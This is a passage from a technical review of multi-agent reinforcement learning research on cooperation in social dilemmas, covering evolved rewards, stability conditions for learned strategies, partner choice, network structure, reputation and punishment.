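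### Evolving the rewards of learning agents

Selection can also work on agents that learn. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used selection to shape what agents found rewarding, while the agents learnt how to behave. Groups of five played one of two games from the contract experiments, either Cleanup, which has a polluted river, or Harvest, where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby.

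Each agent had two neural networks. The policy network chose its actions and learnt them by reinforcement learning. The reward network, which was tiny, added an inner reward u to the apples and penalties the agent received from the game:

u = v₁ · max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·f + b₂).

The input f lists a running total of each of the five players' rewards, which fades by 2.5 per cent per step. The weights v, w and b determine whether an agent is pleased, displeased or indifferent when others eat. These weights changed only through mutation and selection in a population of 50, over a much longer time, and not through reinforcement learning.

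An inner reward can help because the benefits of restraint arrive late. The learners used a discount factor of 0.99, so an apple 200 steps away counts for about 13 per cent as much as an apple now. An evolved inner reward can immediately reinforce behaviour that helps the group later in a 1,000-step episode.

Wang and colleagues first gave every agent its own reward network, formed the groups at random, and selected agents by their own score in the game. In Cleanup, this did no better than having no reward network, and the group's total score went to 0. In Harvest, it did only moderately better than agents that ate as fast as they could, whose group total was about 400 apples. The replicator equation explains the failure. An agent whose inner reward leads it to clean the river helps apples grow for everyone but eats fewer itself, so selection removes that inner reward.

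The researchers then structured selection in two ways. The first was to sort agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators played with each other. In Cleanup, they measured this by how long an agent had spent cleaning. The sorted groups did very well when agents had reward networks, but no better than the baseline when they didn't. Sorting protects cooperators from exploitation, but it does not solve the problem of late rewards.

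Their second structure formed groups at random instead of sorting them. The reward networks were a separate population, and in each episode all five players used the same one. Selection still acted on policy networks according to the individual's score, but on reward networks according to the group's total score. No player could gain by having a more selfish inner reward than the others in the game, because a mutation in the reward network affected all five. These agents did as well as the sorted groups. The inner rewards also differed between the two games. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to find other agents' meals rewarding, while in Harvest the two main weights took opposite signs, perhaps to discourage others from overeating.

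The work of Wang and colleagues is good evidence both that selection can find motives under which learners cooperate and that it will not do so without help. They provided that help either by using a measure of cooperativeness or by selecting reward networks for the group's total earnings, which Baumann's planner also maximized. They also gave every agent perfect knowledge of what the others earned.

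### Evolving how much agents explore

Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, applied selection to a setting of the learning rule rather than to rewards. Their agents were Q-learners in a public goods game, each with a "temperature" T in place of an exploration rate ε. An agent chose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its estimate of the action's value. When T is near 0, the agent almost always chooses the action with the highest estimate, and when T is very high, its choice is nearly random. Agents died at random during learning, and agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to produce their replacements.

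Selection sometimes raised the temperature, sometimes lowered it and sometimes moved it towards an intermediate value. In three-player games where each contribution cost 1 and the maximum reward per head was more than 3, selection favoured more exploration once the reward produced by two contributors passed a certain threshold. When the maximum reward was smaller, it mostly favoured less exploration. Mintz and Fu derived this pattern from equations that average over all possible encounters. Simulations with individual agents gave broadly similar results, but they required so much computation that Mintz and Fu could run only a limited number.

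More exploration does not always lead to more cooperation. In one set of runs, contributions first rose with temperature and then fell towards 50 per cent, the rate of an agent that acts at random. In another set, without selection, groups of five contributed about 85 per cent of the time when they learnt fast and discounted the future heavily, although an agent gave up 1 with each contribution and got back only 0.9. Each agent's payoff depended so heavily on what the other four did that it was a poor guide to the agent's own choice. Selection on temperature therefore changes how quickly agents learn which action earns them more, and in a dilemma that action may be defection.

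### Learning as selection inside one head

Learning and selection can be very similar mathematically. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin (1997) showed in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* that a simple reinforcement rule follows, on average, the replicator equation, a standard model of selection. If the two processes were the same, it would make little sense to ask which of them cooperation requires.

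The donation game shows how. First rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 4. An agent cooperates with probability p. Whenever it takes an action and receives a rescaled payoff u, it moves the probability of that action a fraction θu of the way towards 1, where θ is a small step size. Write u_C and u_D for the expected rescaled payoffs of the two actions. With probability p the agent cooperates, and p rises by θu_C(1 − p) on average. With probability 1 − p it defects, and p falls by θu_D·p on average. The expected change is

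θ·p(1 − p)(u_C − u_D) = −(θ/4)·p(1 − p),

because defecting pays a quarter more on the new scale, whatever the partner does. This is the equation under which cooperators vanished, with one agent's probability in place of a population's share. Mintz and Fu describe Q-learning in similar terms, as evolution among the strategies open to one agent, with a particular form of mutation.

The match holds only on average and for small steps. Under this rule, every positive payoff strengthens the action that preceded it, even if the other action would have earned more. With θ = 1, each round of mutual cooperation cuts both players' probability of defecting by three quarters. Two learners that each start with a 50 per cent chance of defecting therefore have about an 18 per cent chance of cooperating in every round for ever. Luck would have locked them into cooperation, even though each would earn more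 by defecting.

A larger difference is whether the agent learns about single moves or whole strategies. The rule above strengthens single moves according to their immediate payoff, so it cannot represent tit-for-tat. If the agent instead chose between tit-for-tat and constant defection before each match and learned from its total payoff for the match, its learning would follow the earlier calculation for a population, including the threshold. Two such agents that each started with less than a 5.6 per cent chance of playing tit-for-tat would on average learn to defect.

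A Q-learner that remembers the last round can defect once against tit-for-tat, experience the retaliation and go back to cooperating within the same match. In Axelrod's populations, a defector that meets tit-for-tat goes on defecting until the match ends, and only later generations behave differently. At γ = 0.9, the Q-learner's single defection returns 3 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 20 = 18.3, which is 1.7 less than the 20 from steady cooperation but well above the 3 from steady defection. It will usually need to repeat the experiment many times, because each one moves its estimates only part of the way towards the correct values.

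This makes the claim that cooperation must be evolved more convincing for some of Nowak's arrangements than for others. In kin selection, network reciprocity and group selection, the benefit of helping can go to other agents with the same disposition, so an agent that learns only from its own payoff has no reason to help. Selection or a designer would need to change what such agents find rewarding. In direct and indirect reciprocity, the helper itself benefits later, so an agent that values future payoffs can learn to help.

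## The view that reward learning is enough when the environment is right

On this view, selfish agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning will settle on cooperation when their present actions affect their later rewards strongly enough. They do not need fines, selection or any model of how the other agents learn. Geng and colleagues make a detailed case for this, calculating how much agents have to value the future for cooperation to last between two regular partners, among strangers with reputations, in an environment that defection damages, and in groups.

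### A test for stable cooperation

The calculation starts from a candidate strategy and supposes that every agent follows it. For each situation s that an agent can observe, and each action a it could take there, Geng and colleagues work out the long-run reward from taking that action once and then returning to the strategy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · Q(s′, g(s′))

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and g(s′) is the action the strategy prescribes in s′. The sum is over all possible next situations. The strategy passes the test if the prescribed action earns strictly more than every alternative in every situation, including rare ones such as the round after an accidental defection.

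A strategy that passes is stable: learners whose estimates are slightly wrong will return to it. For Q-learners, let Δ be the smallest margin by which a prescribed action beats its best alternative. If every estimate is within Δ/2 of its correct value, the prescribed action still has the highest estimate in every situation, so no agent changes its usual behaviour. Each agent then faces a fixed environment, without the instability that learners normally cause one another. An error in one estimate affects another only through the discounted future term, which multiplies it by γ, so the errors shrink as the agents keep exploring and updating.

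For actor–critic learners, Geng and colleagues assume that the value estimates adapt much faster than the action probabilities they guide. Near the candidate strategy, the probability x of an action that the strategy does not prescribe then changes at a rate proportional to

x · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, g(s))].

If the prescribed action earns more, the bracket is negative and x shrinks towards zero. The same inequality therefore determines stability for both kinds of learner.

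A strategy fails the test if an alternative earns more in even one situation, and Q-learning then has no equilibrium in which agents usually follow that strategy. In the one-round donation game, an agent's move doesn't affect what it faces next, so cooperating always earns c less than defecting and only mutual defection passes. Q-learners that explore too little can still appear to cooperate there because their estimates are wrong. The conditions below assume that exploration is very rare, but a strategy that meets them also remains stable at small enough exploration rates.

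### Two strategies that pass in repeated play

Suppose that two agents play the donation game repeatedly and observe both moves of the previous round. Permanent retaliation here means cooperating only if both players cooperated last time. After mutual cooperation, an agent that continues to cooperate earns b − c in every round, for a total of (b − c)/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns b once and nothing afterwards, because both players then defect for ever. Cooperating is better if

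(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/b.

After any other round, the partner will defect from then on whatever the agent does, so cooperating would only lower the agent's payoff by c. Permanent retaliation therefore passes in every situation if γ exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 in the running example.

Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round. An agent that defects after mutual cooperation gets b. Both players defect in the next round, because their moves differed, and both cooperate again in the round after that, because their moves matched. If V = (b − c)/(1 − γ) is the value of endless cooperation, the defection is worth b + γ²V. Cooperating is better if

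V > b + γ²V.

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), this becomes (b − c)(1 + γ) > b, or

γ > c/(b − c).

In the running example the threshold is 1/2, which is higher than for permanent retaliation because the punishment is milder. At γ = 0.4, for instance, endless cooperation is worth 3.33, while a single defection is worth 3 against permanent retaliation and 3.53 against win-stay, lose-shift. If b is 2c or less, no discount factor below 1 is high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to sustain cooperation.

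At γ = 0.9, two agents that use win-stay, lose-shift in the running example face these long-run values:

| Previous round | Cooperate now | Defect now | Prescribed move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both made the same move | 20 | 19.2 | Cooperate |
| The moves differed | 15.2 | 18 | Defect |

The second row shows that the agent benefits from punishing. If both players defect after a mismatch, their moves match and cooperation resumes in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. An agent that cooperated instead would lose 1 and delay the return to cooperation by a round. The smallest margin in the table is 0.8, so the agents keep to the strategy as long as all their estimates are within 0.4 of the true values.

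Permanent retaliation requires less patience than win-stay, lose-shift, but exploration can undermine it when agents are very patient. According to Geng and colleagues' formula, it is stable in the running example with ε = 0.01 only for γ between about 0.34 and 0.995. Above that range, an agent stuck in mutual defection does better to cooperate, because its partner may cooperate by accident in the same round and so restart cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift has no upper limit on patience. It needs γ above 0.51 at the same exploration rate and above 0.65 at ε = 0.1, and it fails once agents explore more than about 23 per cent of the time.

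### Why tit-for-tat does not last

Tit-for-tat fails the test at every discount factor, although it won both of Axelrod's tournaments. Suppose that both players use it and that one of them considers cooperating in the present round instead of defecting. This costs c now and brings b in the next round, when the partner copies the move. The two players then keep copying each other, so the same cost and benefit recur every two rounds. The total advantage of cooperating is

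(γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

The previous round does not appear in this expression. If γ is above c/b, cooperating is better even when the partner has just defected, and if γ is below c/b, defecting is better even when the partner has just cooperated. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so it chooses the worse action after a defection when γ is above c/b, and after cooperation when γ is below it.

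Suppose the partner defects once by accident at γ = 0.9. If the agent retaliates, as tit-for-tat prescribes, the two players begin alternating defections and the agent gets 11.05. If it ignores the accident, both players return to cooperating and it gets 20. A learner that experiences this will stop retaliating and become an unconditional cooperator. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) likewise gives cooperation at every step as the best strategy against tit-for-tat. The learner's partner will then learn that defecting has no consequences. Always cooperating fails the test too, since each act of cooperation reduces the cooperator's payoff by c and changes nothing later.

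Tit-for-tat can still be an equilibrium in the usual sense, because when γ is above c/b, a player who faces it gains nothing by departing from mutual cooperation. The usual definition covers only the rewards from play that actually occurs, and two tit-for-tat players who never make a mistake never have to retaliate. Learners make mistakes because they explore, so they find out how much reward they lose by retaliating. The programs in Axelrod's tournaments could not stop retaliating, however much it lowered their scores.

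### Reputation among strangers

In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, but later partners may know how it behaved. Geng and colleagues give each agent a good or bad reputation, which a partner sees with probability q. An agent that cannot see its partner's reputation treats the partner as good. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, cooperating makes an agent's reputation good and defecting makes it bad.

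Agents that cooperate only with partners they regard as good can sustain cooperation if

γq > c/b.

An agent that defects against a good partner saves c. In the next round it has a bad reputation, and with probability q its new partner sees this and withholds b. Cooperation is the better choice only if the expected loss from defecting, γqb, exceeds c. In the running example at γ = 0.9, partners need to see reputations more than 37 per cent of the time. If they see them less than a third of the time, the condition fails however patient the agent is. Nowak's condition for selection, q > c/b, has the same form without the discount factor.

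This condition depends on a restriction in the model of Geng and colleagues, which required agents to defect against partners they saw as bad and let them learn only how to treat the others. Under image scoring, an agent that punishes a bad partner gets a bad reputation itself, so by punishing it keeps c and loses γqb, just as it would by exploiting a good partner. When the condition holds, an agent with a free choice would therefore do better to cooperate with bad partners as well. Punishment would disappear, as it does between learners that start from tit-for-tat.

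Rules that take the partner's reputation into account avoid this problem. Eight combinations of rule and strategy, known as the leading eight, let a good agent defect against a bad one and keep its good reputation. Punishing then saves the agent c without reducing its later rewards. Geng and colleagues find that when partners almost always see each other's reputations, all eight are stable if γ > c/b, with no restriction on what agents may do.

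### An environment that defection damages

Agents can also affect each other's future through the environment they share. In Geng and colleagues' two-state version of the donation game, cooperating gives the partner a benefit b_A in a productive state A and a smaller benefit b_B in a degraded state B. The next round takes place in A if both players cooperate and in B if either defects. The agents observe the current state but not each other's earlier moves.

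Cooperating in both states is stable if

γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

An agent that defects once gains c. In the next round both players are in state B, where the agent receives b_B instead of b_A. Their cooperation in that round restores state A. The defection therefore lowers the agent's discounted future payoff by γ(b_A − b_B). With b_A = 3, b_B = 1.5 and c = 1, cooperating in both states requires γ above 2/3. If b_B were 2.5, the loss before discounting would be only 0.5, so no discount factor below 1 would be high enough.

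Unconditional cooperation can therefore last here, although it cannot in the ordinary repeated game. The environment penalizes a defector even if its partner keeps cooperating, so neither agent needs to retaliate or remember anything. A second strategy, cooperating in A and defecting in B, works like permanent retaliation. It needs only γ > c/b_A, but exploration can undermine it in the same way.

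Research on selection had already reached a similar result. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2023) explains that evolution can favour cooperation in a changing environment even if it would disfavour cooperation in each state separately. It also cautions that earlier models assumed individuals always know which state they are in, and Geng and colleagues' two-state games share this assumption. According to *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025), agents in most of this work learn socially. Geng and colleagues extend the result to agents that learn from their own rewards.

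### How large a group can be

The public goods game also has a two-state version, in which the group's contributions are multiplied by r_A in the good state and by a smaller factor r_B in the bad one. The chance of falling from the good state to the bad one equals the fraction of players who defect. The group returns to the good state only if all k players cooperate. Cooperation in both states is stable if

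k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1.

In the good state, a player who withholds a contribution of c keeps c but loses its own share of what the contribution would have produced, r_A·c/k, for a net gain of c(1 − r_A/k). The defection adds 1/k to the chance of collapse, and a collapse lowers each player's payoff in the next round by c(r_A − r_B), so the expected loss is γc(r_A − r_B)/k. Requiring this loss to exceed the gain gives the limit on k. The proviso covers the bad state, where a single defector is certain to prevent recovery. If γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, that prospect is enough to deter defection at any group size.

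If r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 3 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 4.35, so cooperation is stable in groups of four but not in groups of five. In a group of four, a defector saves 0.25 and expects to lose 0.34. In a group of five, it saves 0.40 and expects to lose 0.27. In a larger group, a player benefits less from its own contribution and does less damage by defecting. Greater patience would not make cooperation stable in groups of five, because the limit approaches only 4.5 as γ approaches 1.

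The limit depends on how quickly the environment recovers. Geng and colleagues' general formula includes the probability that recovery succeeds when everyone cooperates. If that probability is 0.25 instead of 1, the limit in this example rises from 4.35 to 7.15, because players have more reason to avoid damage that lasts longer.

Larger groups can also sustain cooperation if everyone contributes in the good state and nobody does in the bad one, so that a collapse ends cooperation permanently. In the same example, the threat of permanent collapse is enough to sustain cooperation in groups of up to 20. But any accidental defection can then trigger a collapse, and the strategy includes no way to recover.

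### What the simulated learners did

Geng and colleagues simulated each arrangement with Q-learners whose initial estimates favoured defection in every situation. The exploration rate ε fell from 1, at which the agents acted entirely at random, to 0.01. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

In the repeated donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, pairs of agents moved from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Agents in a population of 100 learnt to cooperate with partners in good standing when partners saw reputations 90 per cent of the time. In the two-state donation game with benefits of 5 and 2, agents learnt to cooperate in both states. In separate simulations, agents could reach each of the leading eight strategies from constant defection.

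The group experiment had 105 agents, with r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2. At γ = 0.999 the predicted limit is about 4.4. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as the groups grew.

These results agree with the theory, but most of the experiments tested it under easy conditions. The discount factor was 0.999 in every case, while the thresholds are only 0.25 for win-stay, lose-shift at b = 5 and 0.33 in the two-state donation game. Only the group-size experiment compared cases on both sides of a predicted limit. The high discount factor also helps explain why the pairs did not settle on permanent retaliation. At ε = 0.01 and b = 5, that strategy becomes unstable once the discount factor passes about 0.985.

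### Agents that learn over whole strategies

The agents described so far learnt which move to make in each situation. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues had agents choose among 100 complete strategies for the repeated donation game. Each strategy consisted of two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The set included close approximations to tit-for-tat (0.99, 0.01), always defecting (0.01, 0.01) and always cooperating (0.99, 0.99). Each agent assigned a probability to every strategy and raised the probability of those with above-average payoffs against the current population.

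The agents began with equal probabilities for all strategies. Constant defection became the most common strategy at first, then tit-for-tat, then a generous form of tit-for-tat (0.99, 0.24) that forgives about a quarter of defections. The population then cycled between generous tit-for-tat, always cooperating, and a reversed tit-for-tat that defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. Throughout the cycle, cooperation stayed nearly complete and average payoffs near the level of mutual cooperation.

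Generous tit-for-tat does better than the strict form because even a 1 per cent error rate greatly reduces cooperation between strict retaliators. In the long run, two players who cooperate with probability 0.99 after the other cooperates and 0.01 after the other defects cooperate in only half of their rounds. If the second probability is 0.24 instead, they cooperate in 96 per cent. When cooperating gives the other player b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator, this change raises the average payoff per round from 2 to 3.84.

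In this simulation, tit-for-tat helped the population out of defection but could not last. The agents could not use win-stay, lose-shift, because it depends on an agent's own last move as well as its partner's. The result is also closer to evolution than to trial and error, because strategies spread according to the replicator equation and Geng and colleagues calculated the payoffs exactly instead of having the agents estimate them from experience.

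### Patience and the severity of collapse

Earlier work on climate policy included the idea that patience can turn a dilemma into a situation where cooperating is in each player's interest. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) models a public good with a risk of environmental collapse. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) describes the players as cities, states or unions of states, and the learning process as actor–critic. Both papers study self-interested learners whose actions change a shared environment.

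Barfuss and colleagues found that if the collapse was severe and distant enough, greater concern for the future could turn the dilemma into a coordination game, in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate. It could even make cooperation dominant, an outcome they call a comedy of the commons. Under other conditions, even strong concern for the future left the dilemma in place. With more actors, the collapse had to be more severe before they would cooperate, which also resembles Geng and colleagues' finding.

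A comedy of the commons is a stronger result than any that Geng and colleagues obtain. In all their games, constant defection remains stable when exploration is rare. Their degraded state only reduces what cooperation produces, and players who all defect would get nothing from cooperation in either state, so a lone cooperator among them has little reason to protect the environment. If the collapse itself harms everyone, as in the climate model, avoiding it can be worthwhile even among defectors. Barfuss, Donges and Bethge argue in a related paper, *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, that such tipping points can change incentives without any direct social interaction, sometimes in favour of conservation.

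Both models imply that a designer who makes agents more patient by raising γ will not get cooperation unless defection also does the defector enough harm later. In the two-state donation game, for example, agents will not keep cooperating in both states, however patient they are, unless the damage b_A − b_B exceeds c. "The right environment" is therefore one in which defection does that much harm.

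### How far the conditions reach

The exact conditions come from small games whose environments have at most two states. Agents in repeated play remember one round, and the strategies prescribe a definite move in each situation. Geng and colleagues leave longer memory, unequal players, punishment and optional participation for future work. The test still makes sense in sequential social dilemmas, but nobody can list every situation there and solve the equations by hand.

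Stability is also a local property. Learners will return to cooperation after a small disturbance, but they may not reach it from other starting points. Defection was also stable in Geng and colleagues' simulations, though random variation in the agents' experience helped them leave it. By contrast, *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) reports that even in the simplest social dilemmas, naive learners typically reach outcomes that could be improved for some agents without making any worse off. Both findings can be true, because the training settings influence which stable outcome the learners reach.

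## Simulated societies of learning agents: scarcity, partner choice, reputation and sanctions

In a sequential social dilemma, agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as which to do, and one behaviour may be much harder to learn than the other. To study this, researchers train naive learners in simulated societies, vary one feature of the society and see how the agents' behaviour changes.

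### Scarcity and the difficulty of defecting

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach with two games for a pair of agents. In one of them, Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 each, and each apple grows back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove that agent from the game for a while. Hits bring no reward, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues counted frequent shooting as defection.

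Each agent was a Q-learner that used a small neural network instead of a table, and it was rewarded only for the apples it collected. After 40 million steps of training, agents shot each other often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They shot less when apples were plentiful. In the richest settings, apples grew faster than one agent could collect them, so agents were peaceful because they had nothing to gain from being alone and no longer faced a dilemma.

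To see what kind of game Gathering was, Leibo and colleagues used agents from the peaceful settings as cooperators and those from the aggressive settings as defectors. They had these agents play each other and put the average rewards in two-by-two tables. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never shoots back gets no such time.

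In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection. The wolves hunted together more often when the radius or the bonus for both being there was larger. Either they met first and then chased the prey, or one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

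Wolfpack can also produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the two games can look the same in a two-by-two table. But when Leibo and colleagues enlarged the agents' neural networks, defection became more common in Gathering and less common in Wolfpack. A larger network helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering that is defection, because hitting a moving rival requires aiming, whereas collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on what the other agent is doing. In Wolfpack it is cooperation, because hunting together takes more coordination than hunting alone. This is a problem for the argument that better learners will reach defection sooner. That argument holds in the one-round donation game because both moves are equally easy there.

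A higher discount factor led to more defection in both games. In Gathering, shooting takes time now and brings extra apples later. At γ = 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 78 per cent of an apple now, but at γ = 0.9 it is worth only 7 per cent, so an impatient agent has little reason to shoot. Patience favoured cooperation in Geng and colleagues' games because the delayed effects of defection there all harmed the defector.

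These early experiments had only two agents, which could not choose their partners or find out how other agents had behaved in the past. Later work added more agents and let them do both.

### A shared resource

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) applied reinforcement learning to the kind of commons that Hardin described. Harvest, from the contract experiments, is a commons of this kind, and researchers still use it as a test. In the version used in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), 12 agents collect apples for 250 steps. Once they take the last apple, none grow back in that episode. An agent can also tag others with a beam, which stops them from acting for 25 steps.

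In such a world, aggression can also protect the resource. A tagged agent eats nothing for a tenth of the episode, which leaves more apples to grow back. An agent that can keep others away from a patch has a selfish reason to spare some of its apples, because nobody else will take them. However, aggression may leave some agents with very little.

Altmann and colleagues report four measures because no single number captures how well a group does: total reward, equality, peace and sustainability. They define sustainability as the average time step at which agents collect apples, which is low if the group strips the trees early. A group that defends territories could score well on sustainability but badly on peace and equality.

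### Choosing partners

In a large population with random pairing, a defector is soon paired with agents it has not yet harmed. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) let Q-learners choose whom to play. Each payoff was 1 higher than in the running example. At the start of every round, each agent saw the last move of every other agent and picked a partner, who could not refuse. One neural network chose the partner, and another chose the move based only on the partner's last move. Agents received rewards only from the game.

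Agents paired at random quickly learnt to defect and never learnt to cooperate. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first, because none had yet learnt how to choose and a good record brought no benefit. By about 2,500 episodes, they had learnt to pick partners that had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them. From about 5,000 episodes, exploitation fell as agents began to defect against partners with a bad record. This form of tit-for-tat spread, and by 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation was the most common outcome. By then, 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. After 15,000 episodes, a clear majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

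Partner choice gives cooperators more games to play. With these payoffs, a cooperator that picks one cooperator and is picked by three others plays four games in a round and earns 3 in each, for a total of 12. A defector that exploits one cooperator and is picked by nobody earns 4. Repeated play without partner choice doesn't have this effect, because everyone plays equally often.

The added 1 matters for the same reason. It changes no incentives when all agents play the same number of games, but here it ensures that an agent never loses by being chosen. In the original running example, a cooperator would lose 1 each time a defector picked it. In a follow-up, *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), exploited cooperators received negative payoffs and partner choice still led to widespread cooperation, which suggests that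 the result does not depend on the added 1.

When a tit-for-tat player defected against a defector, its own record became bad and others chose it less often in the next round. Unconditional cooperators therefore earned the most during the third phase, although they relied on the retaliators to keep defectors in check. This weakness, which image scoring shares, makes the final society look less secure than its high level of cooperation suggests. More exploration brought the phases on sooner but reduced cooperation at the end. With too little exploration, the agents did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

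The agents learnt to prefer cooperators and to retaliate, but Anastassacos and colleagues built in the right to choose partners, the ban on refusing and an accurate public record.

### Networks and what agents know about each other

Son and colleagues also tested agents that could not choose partners and met only their neighbours on a network. They trained 32 Q-learners on 300 networks of three types, with a benefit five times the cost. In each round, every agent played a randomly assigned neighbour and saw that neighbour's last move.

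Dense networks led to defection. When links were placed at random, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 20 per cent, which gave each agent about six neighbours. When networks grew by attaching newcomers to well-connected agents, mutual defection often passed 80 per cent if each newcomer made three or four links. Sparse networks limited defection but did not end it. Mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent on the grown networks where the average distance between agents was more than three links.

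Son and colleagues suggest that extra neighbours act like a lower discount factor, γ. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to face the same strategy twice in a row, so its present move has less influence on the strategy it meets next. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating stops being the better choice when γ falls to 0.2, which is c/b for their payoffs.

For their third type of network, Son and colleagues started with a ring and moved some links at random, which shortened the paths between agents but left the average number of neighbours at four. Mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent in networks with an average path longer than 3.5 links, and rose above 90 per cent in some networks with an average path shorter than 3. They think that defection spreads faster over short paths. But moving links also breaks up groups of neighbours who are linked to each other, so path length may not be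 the whole cause.

Nowak's rule for selection on networks says that cooperation requires fewer than five neighbours when the benefit is five times the cost. The first two types of network roughly fit this rule, but on the third, agents learnt to defect even with only four neighbours on average. A rule derived for selection therefore does not reliably predict what reward learners will do on the same network.

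Information about opponents could also hinder cooperation. Son and colleagues compared agents that chose their partners after seeing each candidate's last 1, 5 or 10 moves, with or without a code identifying the candidate. Without the codes, all three groups reached similar levels of mutual cooperation, but those with longer records took about twice as long. A long record helps a defector tell unconditional cooperators from retaliators, whose records contain more defections, so it can keep finding partners to exploit.

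When agents saw identities but only one past move, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent. Son and colleagues attribute this to defectors having less to learn. A defector needs to learn only that it can exploit one particular agent, while a popular cooperator has to learn separately to retaliate against each agent that exploits it. With 5 or 10 past moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent, because agents could again respond to behaviour that many opponents shared.

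### Reputations that agents work out themselves

A record of past moves shows what an agent did, but others still have to decide what to think of that agent. Geng and colleagues used a fixed rule for that judgement, as did earlier reinforcement learning studies such as one by Smit and Santos (2024). In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn the rule as well, using a method called COOPER.

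Each COOPER agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before a game, it combines its own scores with those its neighbours share, which Song and colleagues call gossip. It then chooses a move based on the scores, and afterwards updates its partner's score using their last two encounters. Neural networks carry out all three steps and learn from the game's rewards, without being told that cooperators deserve higher scores.

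Song and colleagues tested ten such agents, paired at random, in a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. On a network with a few highly connected agents, they cooperated 72.6 per cent of the time. Policy gradient learners that received the same information but lacked the reputation modules ended up defecting on a fully connected network, even when cooperating cost only 0.1. Cooperation declined when Song and colleagues removed gossip and did not emerge when agents could not revise scores after their own games.

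Reputation can replace repeated meetings only if news of an agent's conduct reaches other agents quickly enough. With the same amount of training, cooperation was only 39.8 per cent among 30 agents and 33.6 per cent among 60. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip spread too slowly in the larger groups, where the average distance between agents was longer. Longer distances seemed to help Son and colleagues' agents, which had no gossip, by slowing the spread of defection. But when agents can share reputations, longer distances also slow the information that protects cooperators.

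Truthful gossip was also an assumption. When Song and colleagues let agents manipulate the scores they passed on, cooperation among ten agents fell to 47 per cent. The starting scores had a similarly large effect. Cooperation was 72.6 per cent when all scores began at 0, 38 per cent when they began at 1 and 56 per cent at −1.

On a fully connected network, the agents developed a rule under which cooperating with a partner lowered that partner's score and defecting raised it. Agents cooperated with high scorers and defected against low scorers, so two partners would alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. Each earned 0.2 when they cooperated and 0 when they defected, an average of 0.1, half of what steady cooperation would bring.

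Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is an equilibrium. They consider an agent that defects when both would otherwise cooperate, gets 0.5, and then loses 0.3 in the next round by cooperating with a defecting partner. But under their simplified two-player rules, an agent's next move depends only on its own last move, so its partner could always defect and get 0.5 every other round, an average of 0.25 per round. Although the agents learnt these rules from reward, the rules as stated do not protect cooperation from a persistent defector.

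### Punishment by the injured party or by others

An agent that defects in retaliation withholds a benefit, while one that punishes takes something away from the offender, whether or not the two will meet again. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, added punishment to a repeated prisoner's dilemma after finding that reputations and memories of past games were not enough to make their Q-learners cooperate.

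Their main experiments used groups of five agents. After each game, the players could punish each other, agents outside the game could punish them, or both. Some groups could also choose partners by reputation. Punishing an agent reduced its reward by 3 and the punisher's by 10. If the target had defected, the environment gave the punisher 7 in one version and 12 in the other, for a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2.

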